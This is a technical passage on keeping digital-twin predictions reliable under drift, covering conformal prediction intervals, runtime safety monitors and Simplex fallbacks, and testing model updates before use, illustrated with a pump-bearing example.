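A small shift hardly changes coverage, so counting misses is a slower way to detect wear than a CUSUM of the residuals. The last column matters more for safety. Widening the interval to about ±2.3 °C restores 90% coverage, but nearly all the misses are then on the hot side, and the chance of exceeding the upper end doubles from 5% to 10%. An operator who compares the upper end with the 85 °C limit would be taking twice the intended risk. Calibrating the upper end separately, using signed residuals, fixes this. To keep the chance of exceeding it at 5%, the upper end has to be 2.645 °C above the prediction.

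Covariate shift can also make intervals too wide. In a small simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), most of the new inputs had little noise. The old interval of ±2.51 covered 94.6% of the outcomes instead of 90%, while a recalibrated interval was only ±2.13.

### Weighting for covariate shift

When only the mix of inputs has changed, Tibshirani and colleagues give more weight to the calibration records that resemble present conditions. The weight of an input x is the ratio of its new probability to its old one,

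w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

Calibration residual i gets the share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the input of the new prediction. The new prediction's own share, with w(x) in the numerator, counts as an infinitely large residual. The half-width q is then the smallest value for which residuals up to q have a total share of at least 1 − α. If the weights are correct and P(y|x) has not changed, marginal coverage is again at least 1 − α.

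In a variant of the pump example, the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 °C with cool water and 1.5 °C with warm water. Warm water made up 20% of the calibration records but makes up 80% of the summer readings. The unweighted interval of ±1.82 °C covered 90% of readings under the calibration mix, but it covers 81% in summer. Weighting warm records by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and cool ones by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 widens the interval to ±2.33 °C and restores 90% coverage. The weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which by the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², falls from 200 calibration records to about 62.

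In practice nobody knows how probable an input is under the old and new conditions, but engineers can estimate the ratio of the two probabilities without measuring any outcomes. They train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and weight each input by p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's estimated probability that the input is new. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. Intervals from ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of outcomes on average without a shift and 82.2% when the researchers resampled the test data to create a shift. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one.

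Weighting doesn't help with a worn bearing, because wear changes P(y|x). For water at 30 °C, which is outside the records, the ratio and the interval are both infinite. Weighting can also fail when the twin's decisions affect its later inputs. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that standard weighting assumes the new input distribution doesn't depend on the training data. A twin that slows the pump whenever its network predicts high temperatures violates this assumption, because the network was trained on that data.

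### Bounding the loss of coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, also weight the residuals, but the user fixes the weights in advance, typically by age. With weights wᵢ between 0 and 1, they prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(R, Rⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

R is the sequence of absolute residuals, including the new one, and Rⁱ is the same sequence with the new residual and residual i swapped. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, the swap does not change the sequence's distribution, so every d is zero and the weights do not reduce coverage. The result also shows that ordinary conformal prediction, in which all weights are 1, loses little coverage when conditions change little.

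For the pump, the distance between the absolute residuals before and after the 1 °C shift is 0.21. If the residuals are independent, each exchange contributes at most 2 × 0.21 − 0.21² ≈ 0.37. With equal weights and only old records, the bound guarantees at least 53% coverage. The true coverage is 74%, so the bound is valid but loose.

Weights that shrink with age, such as wᵢ = 0.99 raised to the record's age in readings, reduce the influence of readings from the old condition. One day after the shift, the old readings hold 23% of the total weight, and the possible loss of coverage is below 9 percentage points. After two days it is about 2 points. Making the weights shrink faster would shorten this period but leave fewer residuals to estimate q from, and if the factor 0.99 is lowered below 0.9, a 90% interval is always infinite.

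Barber and colleagues found that, on Australian electricity-use data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of weighted intervals stayed near it. An owner can't compute the bound during operation because the distances in it depend on the present distribution, which is unknown. Barber and colleagues argue that knowing roughly how conditions change, for example that the drift is gradual, is usually enough to choose sensible weights.

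### Adaptive conformal inference

A twin that soon learns whether each interval contained the measurement can use that information directly. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) replace the fixed α in the quantile rule with a value that changes after every reading:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ (α − err(t)),

where α is the target, γ is a step size, and err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, a hit raises α(t) by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which makes the next interval slightly narrower. A miss lowers it by 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and widens the next interval. Nine hits and one miss cancel out, which is the intended ratio.

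Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any sequence of data, the share of misses after T readings differs from the target by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ).

After 1,000 pump readings, which take about a week, the bound is (0.9 + 0.01)/(1,000 × 0.01) = 0.091, so the share of misses is between 0.9% and 19.1%. After ten weeks, the bound is under one percentage point.

This bound does not limit the errors in any single hour. An hour has six readings, and starting from 0.1 the twin could miss 12 times in a row before α(t) became negative. So all the intervals in an hour of dangerous heating could be wrong while the weekly figure looked fine. Even a useless program that gave infinite intervals 90% of the time and empty ones otherwise would meet a long-run target of 90%.

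The method also takes time to react to the pump's 1 °C shift. If the twin keeps using the residuals from acceptance, α(t) must fall from 0.1 to about 0.022 before the interval reaches ±2.28 °C. Coverage is about 85% after ten hours, according to a rough calculation of the average path. When α(t) is 0.022, three misses close together make it negative, and the interval is infinite until enough hits raise α(t) again. A larger step would speed up the adjustment but cause more of these swings. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their tests on stock-market volatility, where coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected by chance.

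When q is recomputed from recent residuals, smaller corrections to α(t) are enough. *Conformalized Transfer Learning for Li-ion Battery State of Health Forecasting* (2026) uses a sliding window of recent residuals to set 90% intervals on battery health. *OmniST* (2026), a method for forecasting sensor readings, combines a rolling window with the adaptive rule. In its tests, fixed-width intervals covered too few of the later readings. The combination met the coverage target most reliably, but its intervals were wider. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a successor to the adaptive rule, with bounds on coverage over shorter periods that don't require the user to know the size of the shift. These bounds still apply to average coverage, not to individual readings.

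### Coverage on engines, sensors and a manufacturing twin

Lawal and colleagues' comparison also included four conformal methods, all calibrated on old conditions with the same 95% target. Conformalised quantile regression moves both curves of a quantile model outwards or inwards by a conformal correction. The conformal Gaussian process scales its interval with the model's standard deviation.

| Method | Same conditions | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Interval width, hard shift (share of the target's full range) |
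|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted quantile regression | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of those answered | 36% |

The weighted method did best only because it often gave infinite intervals. Under hard shift, it did so for 85% of the test points, and for 98% in the five datasets that required extrapolation. On a concrete-strength dataset, it gave finite intervals for 3% of the points, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value. Better estimates of the weights would not have helped, because under soft shift the method gave infinite intervals for 28% of points with the exact weights and 26% with estimated ones. The limiting factor was the effective sample size. Under soft shift, the method gave infinite intervals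 for at most 1% of points when there were more than 120 effective records.

The turbofan engines are the closest case to a twin that monitors machine health. Split conformal intervals have a constant width. Here they extended about 40 cycles either side of the prediction, in data where the longest remaining life is 125 cycles. Their coverage was 96% on familiar faults and 94% on engines with a new type of fan fault. Coverage probably stayed high because the intervals were already so wide, and a maintenance planner could do little with intervals of that width.

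Coverage fell further for a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian road. Intervals from conformalised quantile regression covered 93% to 97% of observations in the months used for calibration, but 86% to 93% in each of the following winter months. The shortfall began in winter, so monthly checks up to the end of November would have given no warning.

Other recent tests show larger losses of coverage. Chen and colleagues tested a twin of an additive-manufacturing process and found that, without adaptation, the coverage of its 90% intervals approached zero after the process changed. They measured coverage of the nominal response, which is not quite the same as coverage of noisy measurements. In *SteelAgent* (2026), a system that predicts the strength of steel, conformal intervals with a 90% target covered between 37.6% and 91.0% of outcomes, depending on which data the developers held out.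 The average widths stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals, so an engineer could not have recognised the failures from them.

### Labels that arrive late or never

Adaptive conformal inference can correct for misses only after the true values arrive. If the pump's true temperatures came from a laboratory with a week's delay, 1,008 predictions would pass before the first correction. At 74% coverage, about 266 of those intervals would miss, compared with about 101 at the intended rate. The delay also causes the method to widen the intervals too far, because it keeps responding to misses from before the first correction. A smaller step limits this overshoot but slows recovery further.

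Engineers can calibrate a related prediction that they can check sooner, such as next week's vibration instead of the bearing's remaining life, or pool outcomes from similar machines. Covariate weighting needs no new outcomes if P(y|x) is unchanged. A virtual sensor may never have a real reading to compare with. The owner can calibrate its intervals on a specially instrumented test piece, but the resulting coverage applies only to conditions like those of the test. Lawal and colleagues say it is still an open question how few labels would restore coverage after a change of regime.

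### Intervals too wide to use

Wide intervals may accurately reflect uncertainty, as with water at 30 °C. Lawal and colleagues recommend that operators plan for them with a conservative default, a human review or an extra measurement. In other cases, the intervals are wide because the model is out of date. If the pump's engineers add the recent mean residual of 1 °C to each prediction, the 90% interval shrinks from ±2.28 °C back to ±1.645 °C.

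Simulations support updating the model along with its intervals. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026), a model that kept learning while its intervals were recalibrated performed poorly at first, but then gave the narrowest intervals with stable coverage. The method in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises past residuals to match the updated model. In one simulation with a 90% coverage target, its intervals covered 90.5% of outcomes with an average width of 2.89. Four versions of ordinary adaptive conformal inference covered between 91% and 96%, with average widths from 3.86 to 6.27.

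### Failure in one operating regime

The direct remedy for low coverage in one regime is to calibrate each regime separately. Barber and colleagues describe this as the Mondrian approach, which requires exchangeability only within each group. Near 84 °C, collecting the nine pump readings needed for a 90% interval would take about three days, and with only nine, the half-width is the largest residual. Localised conformal prediction is a less strict alternative that gives more weight to calibration records with similar inputs, but these are just as scarce near 84 °C.

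The adaptive rule can also keep a separate α(t) for each regime, so that hits at 70 °C don't offset misses at 84 °C. But the pump would take almost a year to produce the 1,000 readings near 84 °C needed to bring the long-run bound for that regime down to 9.1 percentage points.

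## Limiting what a doubtful prediction can do

None of these methods guarantees accurate intervals in the conditions that matter most, such as a bearing near 84 °C. Engineers therefore also limit the effects of a wrong prediction. They add checks that reject doubtful inputs to the learned component and doubtful outputs from it. After a rejection, a fallback takes over, such as a simpler model, a simpler controller or a person.

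### Checks before and after the prediction

The checks begin with the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions for which a component has approval. For the pump's network, it might be shaft speeds of 1,000 to 3,000 rpm and water between 5 and 24 °C. If the water is at 30 °C, the twin doesn't run the network. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers can verify and certify checks like this because they usually consist of fixed rules. But the rules cover only measured quantities, so they don't catch a worn bearing if nobody measures the wear.

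Fixed ranges also miss new combinations of ordinary inputs, such as high speed with low flow. An out-of-distribution score measures how far a new set of inputs lies from the training data. One common score is the squared distance in Hotelling's T², applied to a single reading. For two inputs that lie a and b standard deviations from their means and have correlation ρ, it is

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

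Suppose the pump's speed and flow have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, their squared Mahalanobis distance from the average, d², is 2.4. If speed is 1.5 standard deviations above average and flow is 1.5 below, d² is 45. With normally distributed inputs, only 1% of familiar readings have a d² above 9.2, so a limit at that value accepts the first pair of readings and rejects the second.

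The twin can reject any prediction whose standard deviation exceeds, say, 1.5 °C. This limit would reject the ensemble prediction with a standard deviation of 1.73 °C, but not a wrong prediction on which all the members agree.

The last check is for physical plausibility. If the bearing normally warms by at most 0.2 °C a minute, the twin can reject predictions more than 3 °C from the latest measurement.

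Plausibility limits can also reject true data. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in May 1997. Its software treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of a faulty data bus and reset the bus. The roll rates were real, and the reset blanked the instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Similarly, a bearing that has lost its lubricant may really warm by 1 °C a minute. An implausible temperature should therefore trigger the fallback and an alert, and the twin should never simply discard it.

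Each check also rejects some good predictions. If four checks each reject 1% of them on separate occasions, the pump runs on its fallback for nearly an hour a day.

### A simple controller that can override a complex one

The standard fallback design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering operations, credits to a 2001 publication by Sha. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a complex controller that may not be fully verified, a verified backup controller, a monitor that watches for imminent violations of a safety limit, and a switch. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747.

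ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers this kind of run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during design. ASTM requires the protective components to meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment. Much of the verification work therefore moves from the network to the monitor, the switch and the backup.

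The pump's backup could be a fixed speed of 2,000 rpm, at which the bearing temperature settles below 75 °C in all approved conditions. Whether this protects the pump depends on the monitor, the time available and the pump's state when the backup takes over.

The monitor has to watch the right quantity, and its alarm has to have an effect. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers still counted as healthy even though its commands no longer reached the fuel pumps. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring properties taken directly from the system's safety case, such as how the fuel is distributed among the tanks.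 For the pump, that property is the bearing temperature. Lin and Dutta (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, also favour monitoring safety directly, because an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily lead to an unsafe outcome.

The temperature at which the monitor must switch depends on how long the bearing can keep warming before the pump slows down. Suppose the bearing warms by 0.2 °C a minute, up to ten minutes pass between readings, the pump takes two minutes to slow down, and heat already in the metal adds another 1 °C. The temperature can then rise by 0.2 × 12 + 1 = 3.4 °C after the last acceptable reading, so the monitor must switch at 81.6 °C to keep the bearing within 85 °C. With a reading every minute, it can switch at 83.4 °C. An owner who wants to run the pump at 82 °C therefore needs more frequent readings than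 one every ten minutes. Neither threshold is low enough for a bearing without lubricant that warms by 1 °C a minute, because its temperature could rise by 13 °C after the last acceptable reading if readings come every ten minutes, and by 4 °C if they come every minute.

A backup is safe only from certain starting states. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls these the high assurance region, and lets the complex controller leave the region only if it can show beforehand that leaving is safe. A larger region takes more work to design but requires less checking during operation. The pump's region also depends on the equipment it cools. If that equipment is already hot, slowing the pump protects the bearing but may damage the equipment, so the backup has to be a standby pump.

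### Using uncertainty in the decision

A fixed limit on uncertainty rejects some harmless predictions. A standard deviation of 1.73 °C hardly matters at a predicted 70 °C, but it does at 82 °C. If the errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the chance of exceeding the 85 °C limit is

P = 1 − Φ((85 − 82) / σ).

This is about 0.1% for σ = 1 °C and about 4% for σ = 1.73 °C. An owner who accepts 2.5%, as in the validation tolerance, would let the pump run until the predicted temperature reached 83.0 °C in the first case but only 81.6 °C in the second.

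The accepted chance must depend on how often the twin makes the decision. If the prediction stayed at 82 °C all day, the bearing would exceed the limit about once every five days with σ = 1 °C and six times a day with σ = 1.73 °C. At the accepted 2.5%, it would still do so between three and four times a day, so 2.5% is acceptable only for a pump that rarely gets that hot.

Small probabilities also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the error distribution. If the errors follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation of 1 °C, the chance at 82 °C is 0.6%, more than four times the figure for a normal distribution.

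### Probability constraints in model predictive control

A program that plans several actions ahead has to check this chance for every candidate plan. Simulating thousands of random outcomes for each plan may take too long. Chen and colleagues avoid this with a network that predicts quantiles directly. If q is the predicted 95% quantile of the bearing temperature, then

Pr(temperature ≤ 85) ≥ 0.95 is equivalent to q ≤ 85.

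The probability constraint becomes a comparison between two numbers. For example, if the network predicts a 95% quantile of 85.6 °C at 3,000 rpm and 84.4 °C at 2,800 rpm, the program rules out the higher speed. Chen and colleagues' controller also reserves part of the control range so that a simple feedback rule can correct deviations from the plan.

The constraint applies to each step separately, so the chance of at least one violation in a six-step hour can reach 30%, even if every quantile is right. Chen and colleagues also warn that drift can make these safety margins invalid. For a plan right at the limit, the pump's 1 °C shift would raise the chance of a violation at each step from 5% to 26%.

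### Errors caught and availability lost

Dario and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of such checks for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They used three measures introduced in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). Safety gain is the share of images where the network is wrong and the check rejects the result. Residual hazard is the share where the network is wrong and the check accepts the result. Availability cost is the share where the network is right and the check rejects the result.

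The researchers placed three monitors in series. A domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approved landing approach. An out-of-distribution monitor rejected images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was extreme compared with the training data. A model monitor compared values from the network's last layer with the ranges recorded for correct detections in training. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The table gives the published results as shares of the wrong, correct and accepted images.

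| Monitors | Wrong images caught | Correct images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors, but largely because they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The accepted results were therefore barely more accurate than the network's results without monitoring. The comparison with random rejection is a little unfair to the domain monitor, which is meant to enforce the approved conditions whether or not the network is right. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors, and they conclude that the remaining availability is too low for safety-critical use.

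They then corrupted the images. With the mildest random noise, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error but rejected 99.8% of all images, leaving the network almost unused. With a medium level of frosted blur, the monitor missed 85% of the errors.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor for a driving network. The network failed in 31 of 100 difficult runs, and the monitor warned of 29 of those failures. It missed the other two because of a gap in its specification. It gave no false alarms in 100 normal runs, which puts the true false-alarm rate below 3.6% per run with 95% confidence. If a pump's monitor had a 3.6% chance of a false alarm at each of its 144 daily checks, operators would get about five false alarms a day.

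### When the network and its monitor fail together

The Collins Aerospace slide deck *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that a learned component "may still contain surprises" but that the architecture keeps them from affecting safety. If so, weak evidence about the component might be acceptable as long as the architecture's monitor is good.

Littlewood and Rushby explain that multiplying two components' failure rates is the wrong way to calculate how often both fail, because some inputs are hard for both. Suppose the pump's network and its monitor each fail on 1% of readings, and all the failures occur in the 2% of readings near 84 °C, where each fails half the time. Even if their failures are independent within that group, both fail on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of readings, which is 50 times the 0.01% found by multiplying their overall rates.

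A monitor can share the weaknesses of the model it checks. With the strongest noise, the monitored network was wrong on 82% of images, and Dario and colleagues' model monitor caught only 6% of those errors because it relied on values computed by the same disturbed network. The monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) is a separate learned model but takes the same inputs as the component it monitors, so a bad sensor can cause errors in both. Adding identical copies of a network doesn't help, because they all contain the same faults. *GURU* cites nuclear operating experience in which such common software faults were the main concern and using different designs was the established defence.

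Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is legitimate. It requires a monitor simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it never misses a dangerous failure. Let f be the rate of dangerous failures of the complex part, p the probability that the monitor is not perfect, and M the rate of failures caused by anything the two share. Then

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + f × p.

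The product is valid because whether the monitor contains a fault doesn't affect when the complex part fails. With one dangerous error per 1,000 hours and p = 0.001, the product is one in a million hours. But if both parts use a thermometer that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, M is ten times larger than the product and determines the result. A second thermometer would then improve safety more than a better network. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues add in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that an assessor's beliefs about the two parts may still be dependent. Someone who finds careless work in one part may reasonably trust the other less, in which case multiplying two separate estimates is too optimistic.

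Collins Aerospace's claim is therefore reasonable for a pump with an independent thermometer, a simple threshold and a backup that works in time. A poor network would mostly reduce production, although each extra dangerous error would be another occasion on which the monitor could fail. The claim is much weaker for a learned monitor, because nobody can plausibly call such a monitor perfect. It is also weak for a virtual sensor, whose estimates replace the measurement that a simple monitor would need. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that even the formal guarantees of Simplex depend on independence assumptions and exclude failures in subsystems that the safety layer neither monitors nor controls.

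A monitor can also become less effective when the network improves. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested five successive versions of a driving network in simulation. Their monitor detected imminent crashes with a laser scanner that the network did not use, and applied the brakes. They ran 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the same actions with it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) also describes this method for measuring added safety and unnecessary interventions.

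Between the second version and the last, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.60 to 0.42 per kilometre, averaged over four levels of traffic. With the monitor active, the rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, and the remaining ones were harder to stop. In the lightest traffic, the share of crashes prevented dropped from 76% to 57%. The simulated car was still very unsafe, so these figures don't show how common the effect is in mature systems. An assessor who assumed that the monitor was still as effective would have underestimated the last version's crash rate with the monitor by 39%. Engineers therefore have to test the network and its monitor together after each update.

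## Updating the model and testing the update before use

Running the pump slowly as a fallback limits the harm from an outdated network but reduces output, so the pump's owner will want to correct the network. An update is also risky because it relies on a short stretch of recent data and can make the model worse without any outward sign. Engineers have to decide which part of the model to change and how to test the change before the twin acts on it.

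### Three kinds of update

The smallest update re-estimates a few physical parameters and leaves the equations unchanged. A Kalman filter can do this if engineers add the unknown parameter to the state it estimates, so that each reading adjusts, for example, a friction coefficient as well as the temperature. Full Bayesian calibration is too slow for frequent updates because it takes thousands to millions of model runs, according to Chen and colleagues.

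*Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (2025) re-estimates the parameters of a simulated twin of the Hörnefors railway bridge. The twin keeps revising the probability that the bridge passes from one damage state to the next, and plans maintenance with the latest values. Such estimates adapt slowly if they count all past records equally. For example, after 2 deteriorations in 100 inspections, the estimated chance per inspection is about 2%. If the true chance then rises to 10% and the next 20 inspections find 2 more, the estimate rises only to 4/120, or 3.3%. The paper suggests forgetting old records as a future extension.

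A larger update keeps the physics model and revises the learned correction δ. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a Gaussian process corrected a simple model of a race car and improved control of the car. They caution that the correction enters at every time step, so a small error in it can grow over a long prediction.

The largest update changes the network's weights. It is the only option when no reliable equations exist, and it needs the most data.

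Different kinds of update can give similar predictions on recent data but different predictions under other conditions, as the two versions of the pump's simulator did at 3,500 rpm. A network retrained on data from only one speed could predict almost anything at other speeds. Chen and colleagues therefore advise considering the source of the mismatch, as well as computing time, when choosing an update. For example, extra friction in the bearing would require a new friction parameter, and an offset in the thermometer would require a constant correction. However, operating data may not reveal the source.

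### Overfitting and catastrophic forgetting

The pump's network may have learned from a year of data, or 52,560 readings. Engineers who retrain it on the first 100 readings after an alarm are using only 17 hours of data. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.8, those 100 readings determine the mean residual only as well as 11 independent ones would. A network with 2,000 parameters can overfit so small a sample, fitting its noise almost perfectly and then predicting the next day badly.

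Catastrophic forgetting is a model's loss of accuracy, after retraining, in conditions that the new data don't include. Suppose a model predicts the temperature of a pump bearing as a + b·v, where v is 0 at low speed and 1 at high speed, a = 69 and b = 10. It correctly predicts 69 °C at low speed and 79 °C at high speed. Then damage makes the bearing run 2 °C hotter at high speed only. The pump runs only at high speed for the next 17 hours, and engineers retrain the model on those readings. Both parameters affect the high-speed prediction equally, so gradient descent raises each by 1. The model now correctly predicts 81 °C at high speed, but it predicts 70 °C at low speed, where the bearing still runs at 69 °C.

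A common remedy is to mix stored past examples into the new training data. After concept drift, some of those examples are wrong because they describe the undamaged bearing. Chen and colleagues therefore want the network to overwrite what is outdated and keep the structure that still applies, such as how quickly the bearing responds to a change of speed.

### Low-rank adaptation

Their method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which developers of large language models use widely. It leaves each trained weight matrix W as it was and adds a small learned correction:

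W′ = W + BA.

W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number that the engineer chooses. Training adjusts only B and A, so the number of adjustable values falls from d·k to r(d + k). With r = 1, a layer of the pump's network with 40 inputs and 40 outputs has 80 adjustable values instead of 1,600. B starts at zero, so the network's predictions stay the same until training begins.

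Adjusting fewer values makes the network less likely to fit noise. The method also assumes that after wear or a change of material, the network's internal features remain useful but should be combined differently. Chen and colleagues present this as a plausible hypothesis for engineered systems. It would be less plausible after a repair that replaced the pump's bearing with a different type.

They also write that keeping W frozen reduces forgetting by construction. However, the twin predicts with W + BA, so its predictions in old conditions can still change. Freezing W does guarantee that engineers can recover the original network by removing BA.

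### Live and idle models

Chen and colleagues keep two copies of the network. The live model informs the controller's decisions. The idle model is a duplicate that the system can retrain and test without affecting the plant. In their first experiment, the procedure had these steps:

1. The gradient-based drift detector raises an alarm.
2. The system waits for one full prediction horizon, ten steps, so that the new training samples contain only measured values.
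3. It collects 100 samples. It trains the idle model on 90 of them for 100 passes and uses every tenth sample to choose the best version.
4. It collects 30 fresh samples and computes the loss of both models on each.
5. If a statistical test finds that the idle model is better, that model becomes the live one. If not, the system collects more data and trains again.
6. After a replacement, it uses 200 samples to estimate the normal gradients of the new model and another 500 to set a new alarm threshold.

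After three failed tests in a row, the system can stop and ask for a person.

Step 4 needs fresh samples because the ten samples from step 3 have already influenced the choice of model. The step 3 samples also come from the same hours as the training data, so testing on them would not show whether the network had learned something peculiar to those hours.

The time this takes depends on the sampling rate. The pump would need 140 readings, or 23 hours, for steps 2 to 4, and the outdated model would stay live throughout. Until then, operators could add the recent mean residual to its predictions or run the pump on its fallback. Recalibrating the detector would take another 700 readings, almost five days, during which the new model would have no valid alarm threshold. Chen and colleagues assume that large changes don't follow one another within such a short time. A pump owner would want a simpler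 monitor, such as the temperature limit, to keep working during those days.

### The paired bootstrap test

For each fresh sample t, the test takes the difference in loss between the two models,

d(t) = L_idle(t) − L_live(t),

which is negative when the idle model did better. Comparing both models on the same sample removes the variation that comes from some samples being harder than others. The hypotheses are

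H₀: E[d(t)] ≥ 0, and H₁: E[d(t)] < 0.

The idle model replaces the live one only if the test rejects H₀ at the 5% level. Chen and colleagues use the pinball loss, summed over all predicted quantiles and all ten future steps.

Chen and colleagues use a moving-block bootstrap, which keeps some of the correlation between neighbouring differences, whereas an ordinary test would treat all 30 as independent. The bootstrap draws random blocks of three consecutive differences, with repetition, until it has a new series of the same length, then computes the mean of that series. It does this 10,000 times. If at least 95% of the means are below zero, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

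For the pump, suppose the idle model's absolute error is 0.20 °C smaller on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 °C. If the differences were independent, the standard error would be 0.11 °C and the update would pass, with p = 0.03. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.5, the block bootstrap gives a standard error of about 0.15 °C and p = 0.09, so the update fails.

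Blocks of three are still too short for strongly correlated data. With a correlation of 0.8, an idle model no better than the live one would, by a rough calculation, pass nearly one time in five rather than one time in 20. Chen and colleagues' data may have this problem, because each loss covers ten steps and the losses of two samples one step apart therefore share nine of their ten measured values. Repeated attempts add to the risk. Even if each test had a 5% error rate, three independent attempts would have a 14% chance of accepting at least one useless update.

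### Results on a simulated linear system

Chen and colleagues first tried the procedure on a simulated system with two states and one control input. The controller had to make one state follow a changing target while keeping both states within limits. The network had 187,278 parameters, and low-rank adaptation with r = 1 adjusted 2,670 values.

The researchers changed the system twice in a run of 3,000 steps. At step 200 they altered its equations, added nonlinear terms and removed the noise. At step 1,500 they altered the equations again and added noise to both states.

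| Event | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Change introduced | Step 200 | Step 1,500 |
| Alarm | Step 207 | Step 1,513 |
| Live model replaced | Step 356 | Step 1,663 |
| Detector recalibrated | Step 1,056 | Step 2,363 |

Detection was quick, and most of the delay came from collecting data. The controller used an outdated network for 319 of the 2,800 steps after the first change.

They then repeated the experiment 30 times with different random noise and compared low-rank adaptation with retraining only the last layer and with retraining the whole network.

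| Part updated | Test before replacement | Runs that missed the second change | Runs with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank matrices | Yes | 0 of 30 | 3, after the second change |
| Low-rank matrices | No | 0 of 30 | 3, after the second change |
| Last layer | Yes | 0 of 30 | 23, after the second change |
| Last layer | No | 0 of 30 | 23, after the second change |
| Whole network | Yes | 9 of 30 | 7, after the first change |
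| Whole network | No | 12 of 30 | 9, after the first change |

How the network is updated affects later drift detection because the detector monitors the updated network's gradients. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that full retraining overfits, which makes the gradients erratic and hides the next change. In this system, the advantage of low-rank adaptation over full retraining is too large to be chance, but zero misses in 30 runs are still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 10%.

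Updating the model was clearly better than not updating it, which gave the largest prediction errors after both changes. The benefit of testing updates before use is much less clear. Models that had to pass the test were about as accurate as those that went straight into use, and with low-rank adaptation their accuracy was nearly the same. The test helped most with full retraining, where it made violations of the limits less variable under noise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the test mainly serves to keep bad updates out, not to improve accuracy. That is hard to evaluate in 30 runs if the updating method seldom produces a bad update.

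Retraining only the last layer or the low-rank matrices after every step, with no detector or test, generally gave smaller tracking errors and fewer violations than the batch procedure, at least partly because it began correcting the model immediately. Retraining the whole network at every step was the worst of the updating methods.

The accuracy comparison favours the batch procedure because Chen and colleagues scored it only between the replacement of a model and the next alarm, and left out runs in which the detector missed a change. They scored the step-by-step methods over the whole run, including the periods just after each change. The comparison of control performance is fairer because it covers all steps for every method.

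### A simulated metal-deposition process

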